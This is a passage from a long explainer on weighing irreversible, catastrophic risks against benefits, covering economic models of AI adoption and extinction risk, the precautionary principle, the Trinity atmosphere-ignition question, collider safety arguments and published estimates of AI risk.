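Narain and colleagues think the irreversibility effect is more robust than these results suggest. They argue that the condition found by Gollier and colleagues is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can hold without it. They consider the real exceptions special cases that probably matter little in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* describes one exception, in which people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

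The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. A rule that covers every kind of information needs stricter conditions than a claim about one particular decision, and a government usually faces one particular decision. If that decision is an all-or-nothing crossing and the information will arrive anyway, Epstein's short proof is enough. The stricter conditions matter more when a society is choosing how quickly to scale something up, as may well be the case with advanced AI.

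### How fast to adopt a transformative technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the idea to a whole economy, with AI as the main example. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance of a disaster, in which the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. A disaster, if there is one, arrives at a random time, and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The damage is greater if the technology is more capable by then. A planner who cares only about expected value decides when each sector should switch.

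The planner learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, that chance starts at 20 per cent, and the expected time until the disaster, if one is coming, is 20 years. Updating by Bayes' rule lowers the chance to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40.

The best policy is to let the sectors with the least potential for harm switch first. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once the planner is fairly sure no disaster is coming. In the example, a disaster would cost a sector between one and five times its output, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption takes about 40 years.

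If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for adopting a technology more slowly when it improves faster. It will do more damage if it goes wrong, and more of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of them.

Different assumptions can reverse this result. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than the new technology's output there, faster improvement becomes a reason to adopt sooner, though adoption should still be gradual. If regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption may be best overall. People might also learn about the dangers, or how to use the technology safely, by adopting it early, which would favour trying it in a few sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman leave this for future work, and note that early adoption could instead increase the risk.

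The most important assumption here is that evidence arrives at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for disinformation, where a few cases may reveal the problem, but much less so for a harm that appears only when nearly everyone depends on the technology. Years of limited use without harm would then provide little reassurance. In the model, the technology also keeps improving at the same rate while the planner holds back its use. If slower adoption deprived developers of money, the technology would improve more slowly and waiting would be less worthwhile than the model implies.

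Without regulation, firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A uniform tax can slow every sector but can't correct the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also propose a sandbox that lets low-risk sectors choose freely whether to adopt the technology and keeps high-risk ones from using it until a set date.

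### Using the wait

A delay is worthwhile only if something changes in the meantime. In the worked example, a society that waits and learns nothing ends up worse off than one that crosses at once. Waiting can do better only if someone carries out research that would give different results for a safe technology and a dangerous one, and if those results could change the decision. If a government intends to cross whatever the result, waiting is worth only 40.5, even with a perfect test.

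A delay can also be worthwhile if people use it to make the technology safer. Suppose that nobody in the example runs a test, but engineers use the time to reduce the danger. Waiting is the better choice if they lower the chance of disaster from 5 per cent to below about 4.5 per cent. If they lower it to 3 per cent, waiting is worth 60.3. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to include such work, giving vaccines, AI safety research and new legal rules as examples. They assume that harms are harder to mitigate once a technology has reached a large scale, which is a reason to do this work early.

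Governments can prepare too. According to *Radical Optionality*, governments that act too early on AI may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, but they may lose the chance to govern it at all if they act too late. The paper recommends that they build the capacity to govern AI while the uncertainty remains. For instance, a government could hire and train inspectors before it knows what rules they will enforce. This preparation makes a later decision to stop more realistic, and it sacrifices much less than stopping today would.

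Each further delay needs its own justification. Suppose the society waits for the test that catches 60 per cent of dangerous cases, and it finds nothing wrong. The chance of danger falls to about 2 per cent, and crossing is now worth about 77. A second delay is worthwhile only if the next test would catch at least 42 per cent of the remaining dangerous cases, whereas the first delay required a test that would catch only 10 per cent. If a second, independent test with the same 60 per cent detection rate also finds nothing, the chance of danger falls to about 0.8 per cent, and even a perfect test would not justify a third delay.

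## How much risk the benefits could justify

Testing can reduce the danger of crossing a threshold but rarely removes it, so a society eventually has to decide how large a remaining chance of catastrophe to accept in return for the benefits. Published answers range from almost zero to 97 per cent. Much of the disagreement is about how much extra wealth is worth and whose lives to count, rather than what the technology might do.

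### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, the AI raises consumption per person by 10 per cent a year, compared with the 2 per cent that the United States has averaged for 150 years. Each year of use carries a fixed chance of human extinction. The society chooses when to stop, and if it survives, its consumption stays for ever at the level it has reached.

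One more year of AI brings growth of g and a chance δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life, v, in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is typically valued at $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is roughly 6. Continuing is worthwhile as long as δ × v is less than g. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for additional money. The society should stop when v reaches g/δ.

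How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion (γ). If γ is 1, utility (the economist's measure of well-being) is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, which can grow without limit. If γ is 2 or more, utility approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year, so that v has to rise from 6 to 10 before the society should stop. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, the society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has run a total risk of 4 per cent. If γ is 3, it should stop after about two and a half years.

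If the risk is 2 per cent a year, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the society should never start, whichever of these values of γ is right. Jones says he made up both risk figures. At 1.5 per cent, a society with logarithmic utility should stop after less than seven years. No expert could currently measure the difference between Jones's two figures, yet it determines whether the society should use AI for forty years or not at all.

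### A simplified calculation

A single gamble makes the reasoning easier to follow. Let the utility of being dead be 0 and the utility of life at today's consumption be 6, so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. If consumption rises to c times today's level, utility becomes:

- 6 + ln c, if γ is 1
- 7 − 1/c, if γ is 2
- 6.5 − 1/(2c²), if γ is 3

A society that accepts an extinction risk of δ breaks even when (1 − δ) × new utility equals its current utility of 6. If consumption rises tenfold and utility is logarithmic, the new utility is 6 + 2.30 = 8.30, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/8.30, or about 28 per cent. If γ is 2, the new utility is 6.9 and the limit falls to 13 per cent. Even unlimited consumption would then raise utility no higher than 7, so the acceptable risk would be at most one in seven.

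| Benefit | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the consumption | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Unlimited consumption | any risk short of certain death | 14% | 7.7% |
| Twice the remaining life, same consumption | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the consumption and twice the remaining life | 64% | 57% | 54% |

Jones finds the implication that infinite wealth would justify almost any risk unappealing, and notes that economists usually assume a γ above 1 anyway.

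When γ is above 1, longer life raises the acceptable risk much more than wealth does, because extinction takes away years of life and the technology would add them, and no ceiling reduces the value of those years. In a second model, Jones assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10 per cent growth, the highest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent if γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent if γ is 3. These limits are below 50 per cent because Jones gives less weight to years further in the future.

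His limits for wealth alone are also lower than those in the table. For unlimited consumption and a γ of 2, he gets 7.1 per cent, exactly half of one in seven. In his model, consumption would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, which would close half the gap to the ceiling. The table leaves out this growth, so it overstates what AI would add.

It also assumes that everyone has average consumption. A person with half of average American consumption has a utility of 5 if γ is 2, and could accept a 29 per cent risk for unlimited consumption. At a quarter of the average, the acceptable risk is 57 per cent. Jones points out that poor people have more reason to take such gambles than rich people do, much as Baum's sick and penniless player had more reason to play roulette.

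The 50 per cent limit for a doubled life is also open to doubt. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, even with a $10,000 bonus for winning. Perhaps they value later years less than earlier ones. Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26 for years of life, a typical value from health economics, which would lower the limit to about 40 per cent.

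Jones's model and the table compare crossing now with never crossing, so they leave out the value of waiting. Jones acknowledges that a society might do better to delay while it makes the AI safer, and he examined spending on safety in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025). Neither the model nor the table allows for any outcome between success and extinction. The table also leaves out people who are born later, whereas Jones's second model includes them but discounts the future.

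### Who counts

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counts everyone who might ever live. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars, and assumes that ten billion people could live around an average star. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

Bostrom takes this as a reason for caution rather than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades. A delay would therefore lose a tiny share of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He calculates that, for a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The order of magnitude is right, since 10 million years is 1 per cent of a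 billion.

In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so the highest acceptable risk is 97 per cent. That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three.

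To see how the two papers differ, suppose a society can launch a superintelligence today with a 20 per cent chance of extinction, or in 50 years with a 5 per cent chance.

- **Counting only people now alive.** Launching today gives them 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years each on average. Waiting gives them about 410, because more than 70 per cent of them die before the launch.
- **Counting everyone who might live over the next billion years.** Launching today saves 80 per cent of that future. Waiting saves 95 per cent, minus 50 years, which is too little to notice.

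The two calculations use the same facts but give opposite answers. Bostrom has not changed his mind, because the 2003 paper already says that someone who cares mainly about existing people should put more emphasis on speed. He told critics of the new paper that he would not argue that this stance is correct or endorse it all things considered, but that it might be part of a better view. This did not reassure some readers, including the mathematician Olle Häggström, who in *Full speed ahead* calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

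Counting future people favours caution here only because the society can launch later. If it must choose between now and never, refusing also deprives future people of the benefits. Jones considers a world in which the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future. If AI would permanently double everyone's lifespan, a utilitarian in that world would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction. In another of his examples, the limit exceeds 90 per cent, but only because he chooses a discount rate so close to zero that longer lives make the future almost eleven times as valuable.

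Neither of Bostrom's answers is easy to accept. The 2003 standard implies that hundreds of thousands of generations should go without the benefits of advanced technology to make extinction one percentage point less likely. The 97 per cent rule treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Bostrom notes in passing that his probability could stand for the expected fraction of people killed. Jones concedes that his model also treats the two as equivalent, and that many people instinctively consider extinction worse, which would lead to lower limits on acceptable risk.

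The choice of whom to count also affects how developers might behave. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Binder therefore worries that spreading safety techniques could sometimes increase the danger, presumably because a safer system would tempt such people to launch when they otherwise would not.

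### How long the living should wait

Even someone who counts only existing people has a reason to delay if the technology is getting safer. In the basic timing model of Bostrom's 2026 paper, people die at a rate m₀ before the launch and a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one, while the chance of catastrophe falls at a rate r. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year reduces that chance by more than it costs in ordinary deaths. Solving his equations gives the level of risk at which people should stop waiting:

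(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With 40 years left on average, m₀ is 1/40. If safety work reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, the formula gives a launch threshold of about 19 per cent. A society that starts with a 50 per cent risk should wait about nine years for the risk to fall to that level, while one that starts at 10 per cent should launch immediately. If safety work halves the risk every year, the threshold is about 3 per cent, which the society that starts at 50 per cent reaches in less than four years. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, the same society should not wait, because too many people would die in the meantime.

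Older people should accept a riskier launch than younger people. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, a person who expects to live ten more years should accept a launch once the risk falls to 48 per cent, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it falls to 13 per cent. Bostrom expects the sick and the poor to prefer earlier launches too, because they have less to lose, and he argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay.

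One could object that seventy years is already a full life, so living longer adds little. Bostrom replies that old age seems unattractive largely because of illness and loneliness, which a successful technology might remove. Many old people already value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

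Bostrom then divides the period before launch into two phases. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the system itself, and he expects safety to improve very quickly for a few months and then more slowly. In his models, the best policy is often to develop the system fast and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on people being able to build the system without deploying it and keep it contained in the meantime, so the pause would come too late if building the system were itself the dangerous step.

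### When nobody knows the odds

Anyone who maximises expected utility must accept some chance of human extinction in return for any improvement, however small. *Catastrophic Risk*, by the philosopher Orri Stefánsson, gives the example of a 0.1 per cent increase in world output. In the simplified calculation above, a permanent 0.1 per cent rise in consumption would justify a one in 6,000 chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is about 1.3 million expected deaths.

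Stefánsson thinks this is less strange than it sounds, since people will accept a small risk of death to cross a road for a $10 bill. But like the roulette player, they risk only their own lives, and whether anyone may risk other people's lives in this way depends on consent.

Stefánsson separates cases by how much people know. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth. For climate change, people may know only that the chance of catastrophe is, say, at least 10 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, he thinks people know that it is possible but have no reliable probability. Experts will guess, but he doubts that anyone should base a decision on their exact numbers.

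Maximin avoids probabilities altogether. It tells people to compare the worst possible outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is absurd, since nobody would ever cross a road. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, therefore adapts conditions from John Rawls that limit when to use it:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones they have.
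2. They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic, so that a far-fetched disaster doesn't decide the matter.

The second condition closely resembles Jones's ceiling on well-being. If γ is 2, a society at today's American standard of living already has six sevenths of all the utility that consumption could provide, so it has little to gain by taking the risk. The condition is much harder to meet for a poor society, or for anyone dying of a disease the technology might cure.

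The third condition fails if refusing could also end in extinction, as in Baum's example, where humanity is already likely to die out. The worst outcome is then the same either way, so maximin does not favor either choice.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the idea that precaution has a single central principle. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation that together match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does, and argues that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. This seems a fair warning against measuring precaution on a single scale, though Gardiner's conditions remain a useful check on when worst-case reasoning makes sense.

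A decision rule can also fall between maximin and expected utility. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes: people don't know the probabilities, and bad outcomes deserve more attention even when people do know them. The paper argues that the second reason is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. One simple way to give bad outcomes more weight is to square the chance of success before multiplying. With a γ of 2, this lowers the highest acceptable risk for a tenfold rise in consumption from 13 to about 7 per cent.

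### Ruin and repeated crossings

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that some risks are different in kind because they threaten ruin, the total failure of a system. They would forbid any action suspected of risking severe worldwide harm to health or the environment until scientists are nearly certain that it is safe, and they place the burden of proof on those who propose it.

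Ruin matters so much because it rules out recovery. A gambler who loses a small stake can win it back, but one who loses everything cannot play again, however good the later bets would have been. Small risks of ruin also add up when repeated. If a society crosses fifty thresholds, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, its total chance of disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 per cent. After a hundred crossings, it is 63 per cent. To keep the total risk over fifty crossings below 1 per cent, the society would have to limit the risk of each to about one in 5,000.

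It matters whether the risks of the crossings are independent. If the only doubt is whether a whole family of technologies is deadly, and the first crossing would reveal the answer, the other forty-nine add no risk.

An expected-utility calculation can take accumulating risk into account. Suppose that each crossing makes people 10 per cent richer at a 1 per cent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, the society should stop after four crossings, at a total risk of about 4 per cent. With logarithmic utility, it should stop after thirty-seven, at a total risk of 31 per cent. People go wrong when they judge each crossing separately and ignore the total. Stefánsson describes a regulator who ignores the risk from each of many chemicals because each is trivial, and so permits a dangerous combination. Societies seem especially likely to make this mistake with new technologies, because different agencies,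 countries and generations decide about each one.

Refusing a technology can also mean taking a risk repeatedly. If a society faces a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction every year from other causes, its cumulative risk passes 10 per cent within 22 years. A technology that permanently removed this danger could justify a single 10 per cent risk of extinction, even for people who care only about survival, if nothing safer could remove the danger.

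### Limits to precaution

Sunstein's main objection to the precautionary principle is that, taken literally, it forbids every option. A government that bans a genetically modified crop may leave farmers using more pesticide, which could also cause serious harm. If the government must prove every choice safe before making it, it can neither permit nor ban the crop.

Taleb and colleagues reply that they avoid paralysis by confining the principle to particular domains and problems, so that ordinary dangers don't trigger it. This restriction helps with the crop if the pesticide causes only local harm and the crop threatens something worldwide, but not when both options carry a risk of ruin, as they may if a new technology would protect people against another catastrophe. Gardiner's conditions have the same limitation.

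Christian Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, replies to the paralysis problem by making precaution a matter of degree. People have to consider every option, including the status quo, and ask how much it is worth giving up for each precaution. He calls this the price of precaution, which covers direct costs, new risks that the precaution creates, and lost or delayed benefits. A government might tolerate higher pesticide use for some years while researchers study the crop's ecological effects, but not for ever.

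Existential risks make that limit difficult to set. If the possible loss is practically unlimited, even a vague chance of it seems to justify another year of study, and then another, until society has spent everything it has, which is Munthe's black hole. In the earlier example of testing a technology, a third delay was not worthwhile even for a perfect test, but only because the possible loss was finite.

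Munthe compares people who worry about existential risk to Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of eternal damnation was reason enough to practise religion. If they set no limit on what they would give up to avoid extinction, he asks, why don't they practise religion too? Häggström answered that rival religions give conflicting advice, and that the evidence for existential risks is much better than the evidence for hell. Munthe thinks this assumes a cut-off for weak evidence without justifying it. Munthe dismisses the reply too quickly, since researchers can test whether a modified virus spreads between ferrets, and no comparable experiment exists for damnation. But Häggström's answer only tells people which dangers to take seriously, and they still need to decide how much to give up to avoid them.

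One of Munthe's two solutions is to look for an option that is good enough. The options might run from using a technology immediately, through longer and longer investigations, to never using it. If one of the investigations in the middle is good enough, less caution would be irresponsible, and more caution becomes increasingly hard to justify.

The standard for a good enough outcome can't simply be the midpoint of the available options. Munthe imagines people who already live for 300 years and could use a risky technology to reach 400 or 500. They should be very cautious, because their situation is already splendid. If people live for only 30 years and the technology might give them 40 or 50, caution is much less attractive. This matches Jones's model, where poorer people can accept larger risks. Munthe admits, however, that he has no worked-out standard for what is good enough.

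He slightly prefers his other proposal, which is to set end points and exit points before the investigation begins. People are reluctant to start a vague and endless project, and once they start, they tend to find reasons to continue. Setting a limit beforehand helps with both problems, though he accepts that the limit will be somewhat arbitrary.

When crossing a threshold can't be undone, ending the investigation into a technology's safety is different from approving the technology. A society that sets a deadline for the investigation also needs to decide in advance what it will do if researchers still can't tell by then whether the technology is safe.

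## Estimating the chance of catastrophe beforehand

To estimate the chance that a new technology will end the world, people have to reason from a theory of how the technology works, find something similar in nature, or rely on judgement. They have no records of past cases like the records of millions of houses that insurers use to estimate the risk of a house fire.

Nobody can really check an estimate of catastrophic risk afterwards. Suppose one physicist puts the chance that an experiment will kill everyone at 5 per cent and another puts it at one in a million. If everyone survives, the result favours the second physicist by odds of only about 1.05 to 1, because survival was likely on either view. If everyone dies, nobody remains to compare the forecasts. Other people therefore have to judge the estimate before the experiment, by examining the reasoning behind it.

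### The Trinity test

In 1942, Edward Teller, one of about eight physicists working on the theory of the atomic bomb in Berkeley, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If the bomb heated the air enough, each reaction might set off more until the whole atmosphere had burned. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) includes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, recalled what happened next.

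Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, called Teller's idea a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely", and Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. According to a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe had doubted the idea from the first minute. He thought Teller had made unjustified assumptions, and said he would not have bothered to go to Michigan to discuss it with Compton.

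At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, and the two wrote a report with Cloyd Marvin. They argued that a nuclear fire, like an ordinary one, spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. In extremely hot air, electrons give off radiation, and most of it escapes because air is transparent to it. The three physicists compared this loss with the energy that nitrogen reactions would release. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately assumed a dangerously high rate. The loss still exceeded the energy released at every temperature. The margin was narrowest, a factor of about 1.6, at over 100 billion degrees, and no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature.

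They did not claim certainty. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that they mentioned a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way. They also wanted further work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. They gave no probability of catastrophe and no basis for calculating one.

The report was written after the test of July 1945. IF PAN, the physics institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences, dates it to April 1946. Bethe insisted that the physicists had settled the matter before the test, so the report presumably describes work they had already done. Still, nobody could have reviewed the report before the test, though people now cite it for the safety of Trinity.

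Very few people knew that anyone had asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The report circulated inside Los Alamos and, according to Nautilus, remained secret until 1973. Shortly before the explosion, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain it would not, and that his only worry was whether a component he had helped design would work.

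### Compton's three in a million

The public knew little about the episode until 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine. By her account, he had decided to stop the test if the calculated chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and it came out slightly lower. He reportedly said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

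Later accounts disagree about the figure and its origin. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. In 1975 the physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe as writing that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but "simply impossible". When Kent asked him about the figure in 2000, Bethe gave a different explanation through an intermediary, saying that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

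Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look as if he had gambled with everyone's life. That inference seems reasonable but not strong, since Compton may not have cared what a magazine printed. It is much clearer that no calculation could have produced the figure.

If the story is true, Compton was right to choose a limit before he saw the estimated risk, but he chose it for everybody without asking them. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

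According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". He called it impossible only later. He was right about the physics. But in 1954 designers from the same laboratory predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and killed one of the boat's crew. The designers were experts in a hard science who knew the stakes, and before the explosion their confidence would have looked much like Bethe's.

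### Asking the Moon

Particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, later raised a similar question. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven or the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN might destroy the Earth. They worried that a collision could create a black hole or a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert ordinary atomic nuclei into more of itself. They also worried that empty space might collapse into a lower-energy state, in a bubble that would expand at the speed of light.

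Physicists had better evidence than theory alone for the safety of colliders. The Moon has survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays, many of them with more energy than any collider can produce. The survival of stars supports the same argument.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes two gaps in the argument that colliders are safe because the Moon has survived cosmic rays. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Moon at enormous speed and might not react with anything, whereas a head-on collision in a collider could leave one almost at rest. Arnon Dar and colleagues addressed this in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any resulting strangelets, and forming stars would absorb them. If such strangelets were dangerous, astronomers should see more exploding stars than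 they do. Dar's team concluded that the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was below one in 500 million a year.

In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found the other gap in the safety argument for RHIC, which had already been running for five years. Even if planets were constantly being destroyed, any observers would live on one that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that the risk is low. The date of the Earth's formation is better evidence, because if planets were soon destroyed, most observers would live on ones that formed early, and the Earth formed fairly late. The corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

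Kent raised a different objection, which did not depend on new physics. RHIC's reviewers had declared their risk estimates low enough without asking how low they needed to be. Dar's team had set an upper limit of one in 50 million on the chance of catastrophe over ten years of operation. With six billion people at risk, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Dar's team had also called it safe to run the machine for 500 million years, although their own limit allows up to a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

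A second team, led by Wit Busza, had described a bound of one in 5,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the team withdrew the remark, recalculated, and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, nobody went back to the American government, which he understood had approved the experiments on the basis of the original version.

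These figures are upper limits, not estimates, so a limit of one in 50 million is compatible with no risk. Kent accepts that the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets is generally considered convincing. But the first papers presented the limits as reassuring by themselves. Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone did the calculation, and argued that consistency with British rules on nuclear waste would require a risk far below one in a million billion a year.

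Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed an easier standard, under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is. Kent rejected this standard. He argued that although everyone dies eventually, this would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 extra people a year who had never agreed to the risk.

For the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (2008) offered a stronger argument about black holes, built in three layers:

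1. Several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once.
2. If black holes don't evaporate, those made by cosmic rays should keep an electric charge, which would make them stop inside the Earth. The Earth has survived these, so a collider's black holes would be a special danger only if black holes could shed their charge but not evaporate, an unlikely combination.
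3. If even that is possible, a black hole would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or grow fast enough that cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Each layer matters only if the ones before it fail. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability, and concluded that there was no significant risk.

### What if the argument is wrong?

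A safety report can calculate the chance of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The total risk is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the calculated risk, multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument fails, multiplied by the chance that it fails.

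Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possible flaw alone contributes a risk of one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Even if the report had put the risk at one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

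The report's chance of error may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Errors can occur in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating, which was an error in theory, while the error at Castle Bravo was in the model. If each of the roughly 30 steps in Dar's argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of failing.

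The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues illustrate this with the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent for the risk to be acceptable. They saw no basis for assuming so low a figure and wanted more analysis before the collider started.

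This seems too pessimistic about colliders. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, and when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the safety argument for RHIC, the upper limit on the risk went down. Someone who finds a mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe should inspect the bridge, but most such bridges stand. The formula still shows that the reviewers needed to address this number, which they hadn't done.

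A second argument reduces the estimated risk much more than another decimal place does. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example drops to about two in a billion. But if both rely on an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the total is about one in ten million. Kent warned that the two main arguments for RHIC overlapped in this way, since the cosmic-ray limits also depended on theory.

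Judges are badly placed to assess such risks. In 2008, a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a lawsuit by opponents of the LHC for lack of jurisdiction, without considering the physics. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes the difficulty facing a court that does consider it. Physicists had published no probability of a black-hole disaster, although at a conference Mangano once mentioned one below 10⁻⁴⁰. A judge could safely ignore a risk that small, but the chance that the figure is wrong must be vastly greater, and to assess that chance the judge would need to understand the physics or trust somebody who does.

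### Probabilities for AI

Nobody has an equivalent of the nitrogen calculation for advanced AI. Konopinski's team could assume the worst about nitrogen because the laws of physics limited how bad it could be. No known law similarly limits what an AI system that nobody has trained yet will do, and there is no natural evidence about superintelligence comparable to the Moon's long survival under cosmic rays. People argue instead from incentives, analogies and experiments on existing models, and any probability they state is a judgement about how much those arguments prove.

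Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely and often concern different events. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues in late 2023, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, in December 2024 put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. In September 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which might include much more than extinction. Others, such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun, put the risk close to zero.

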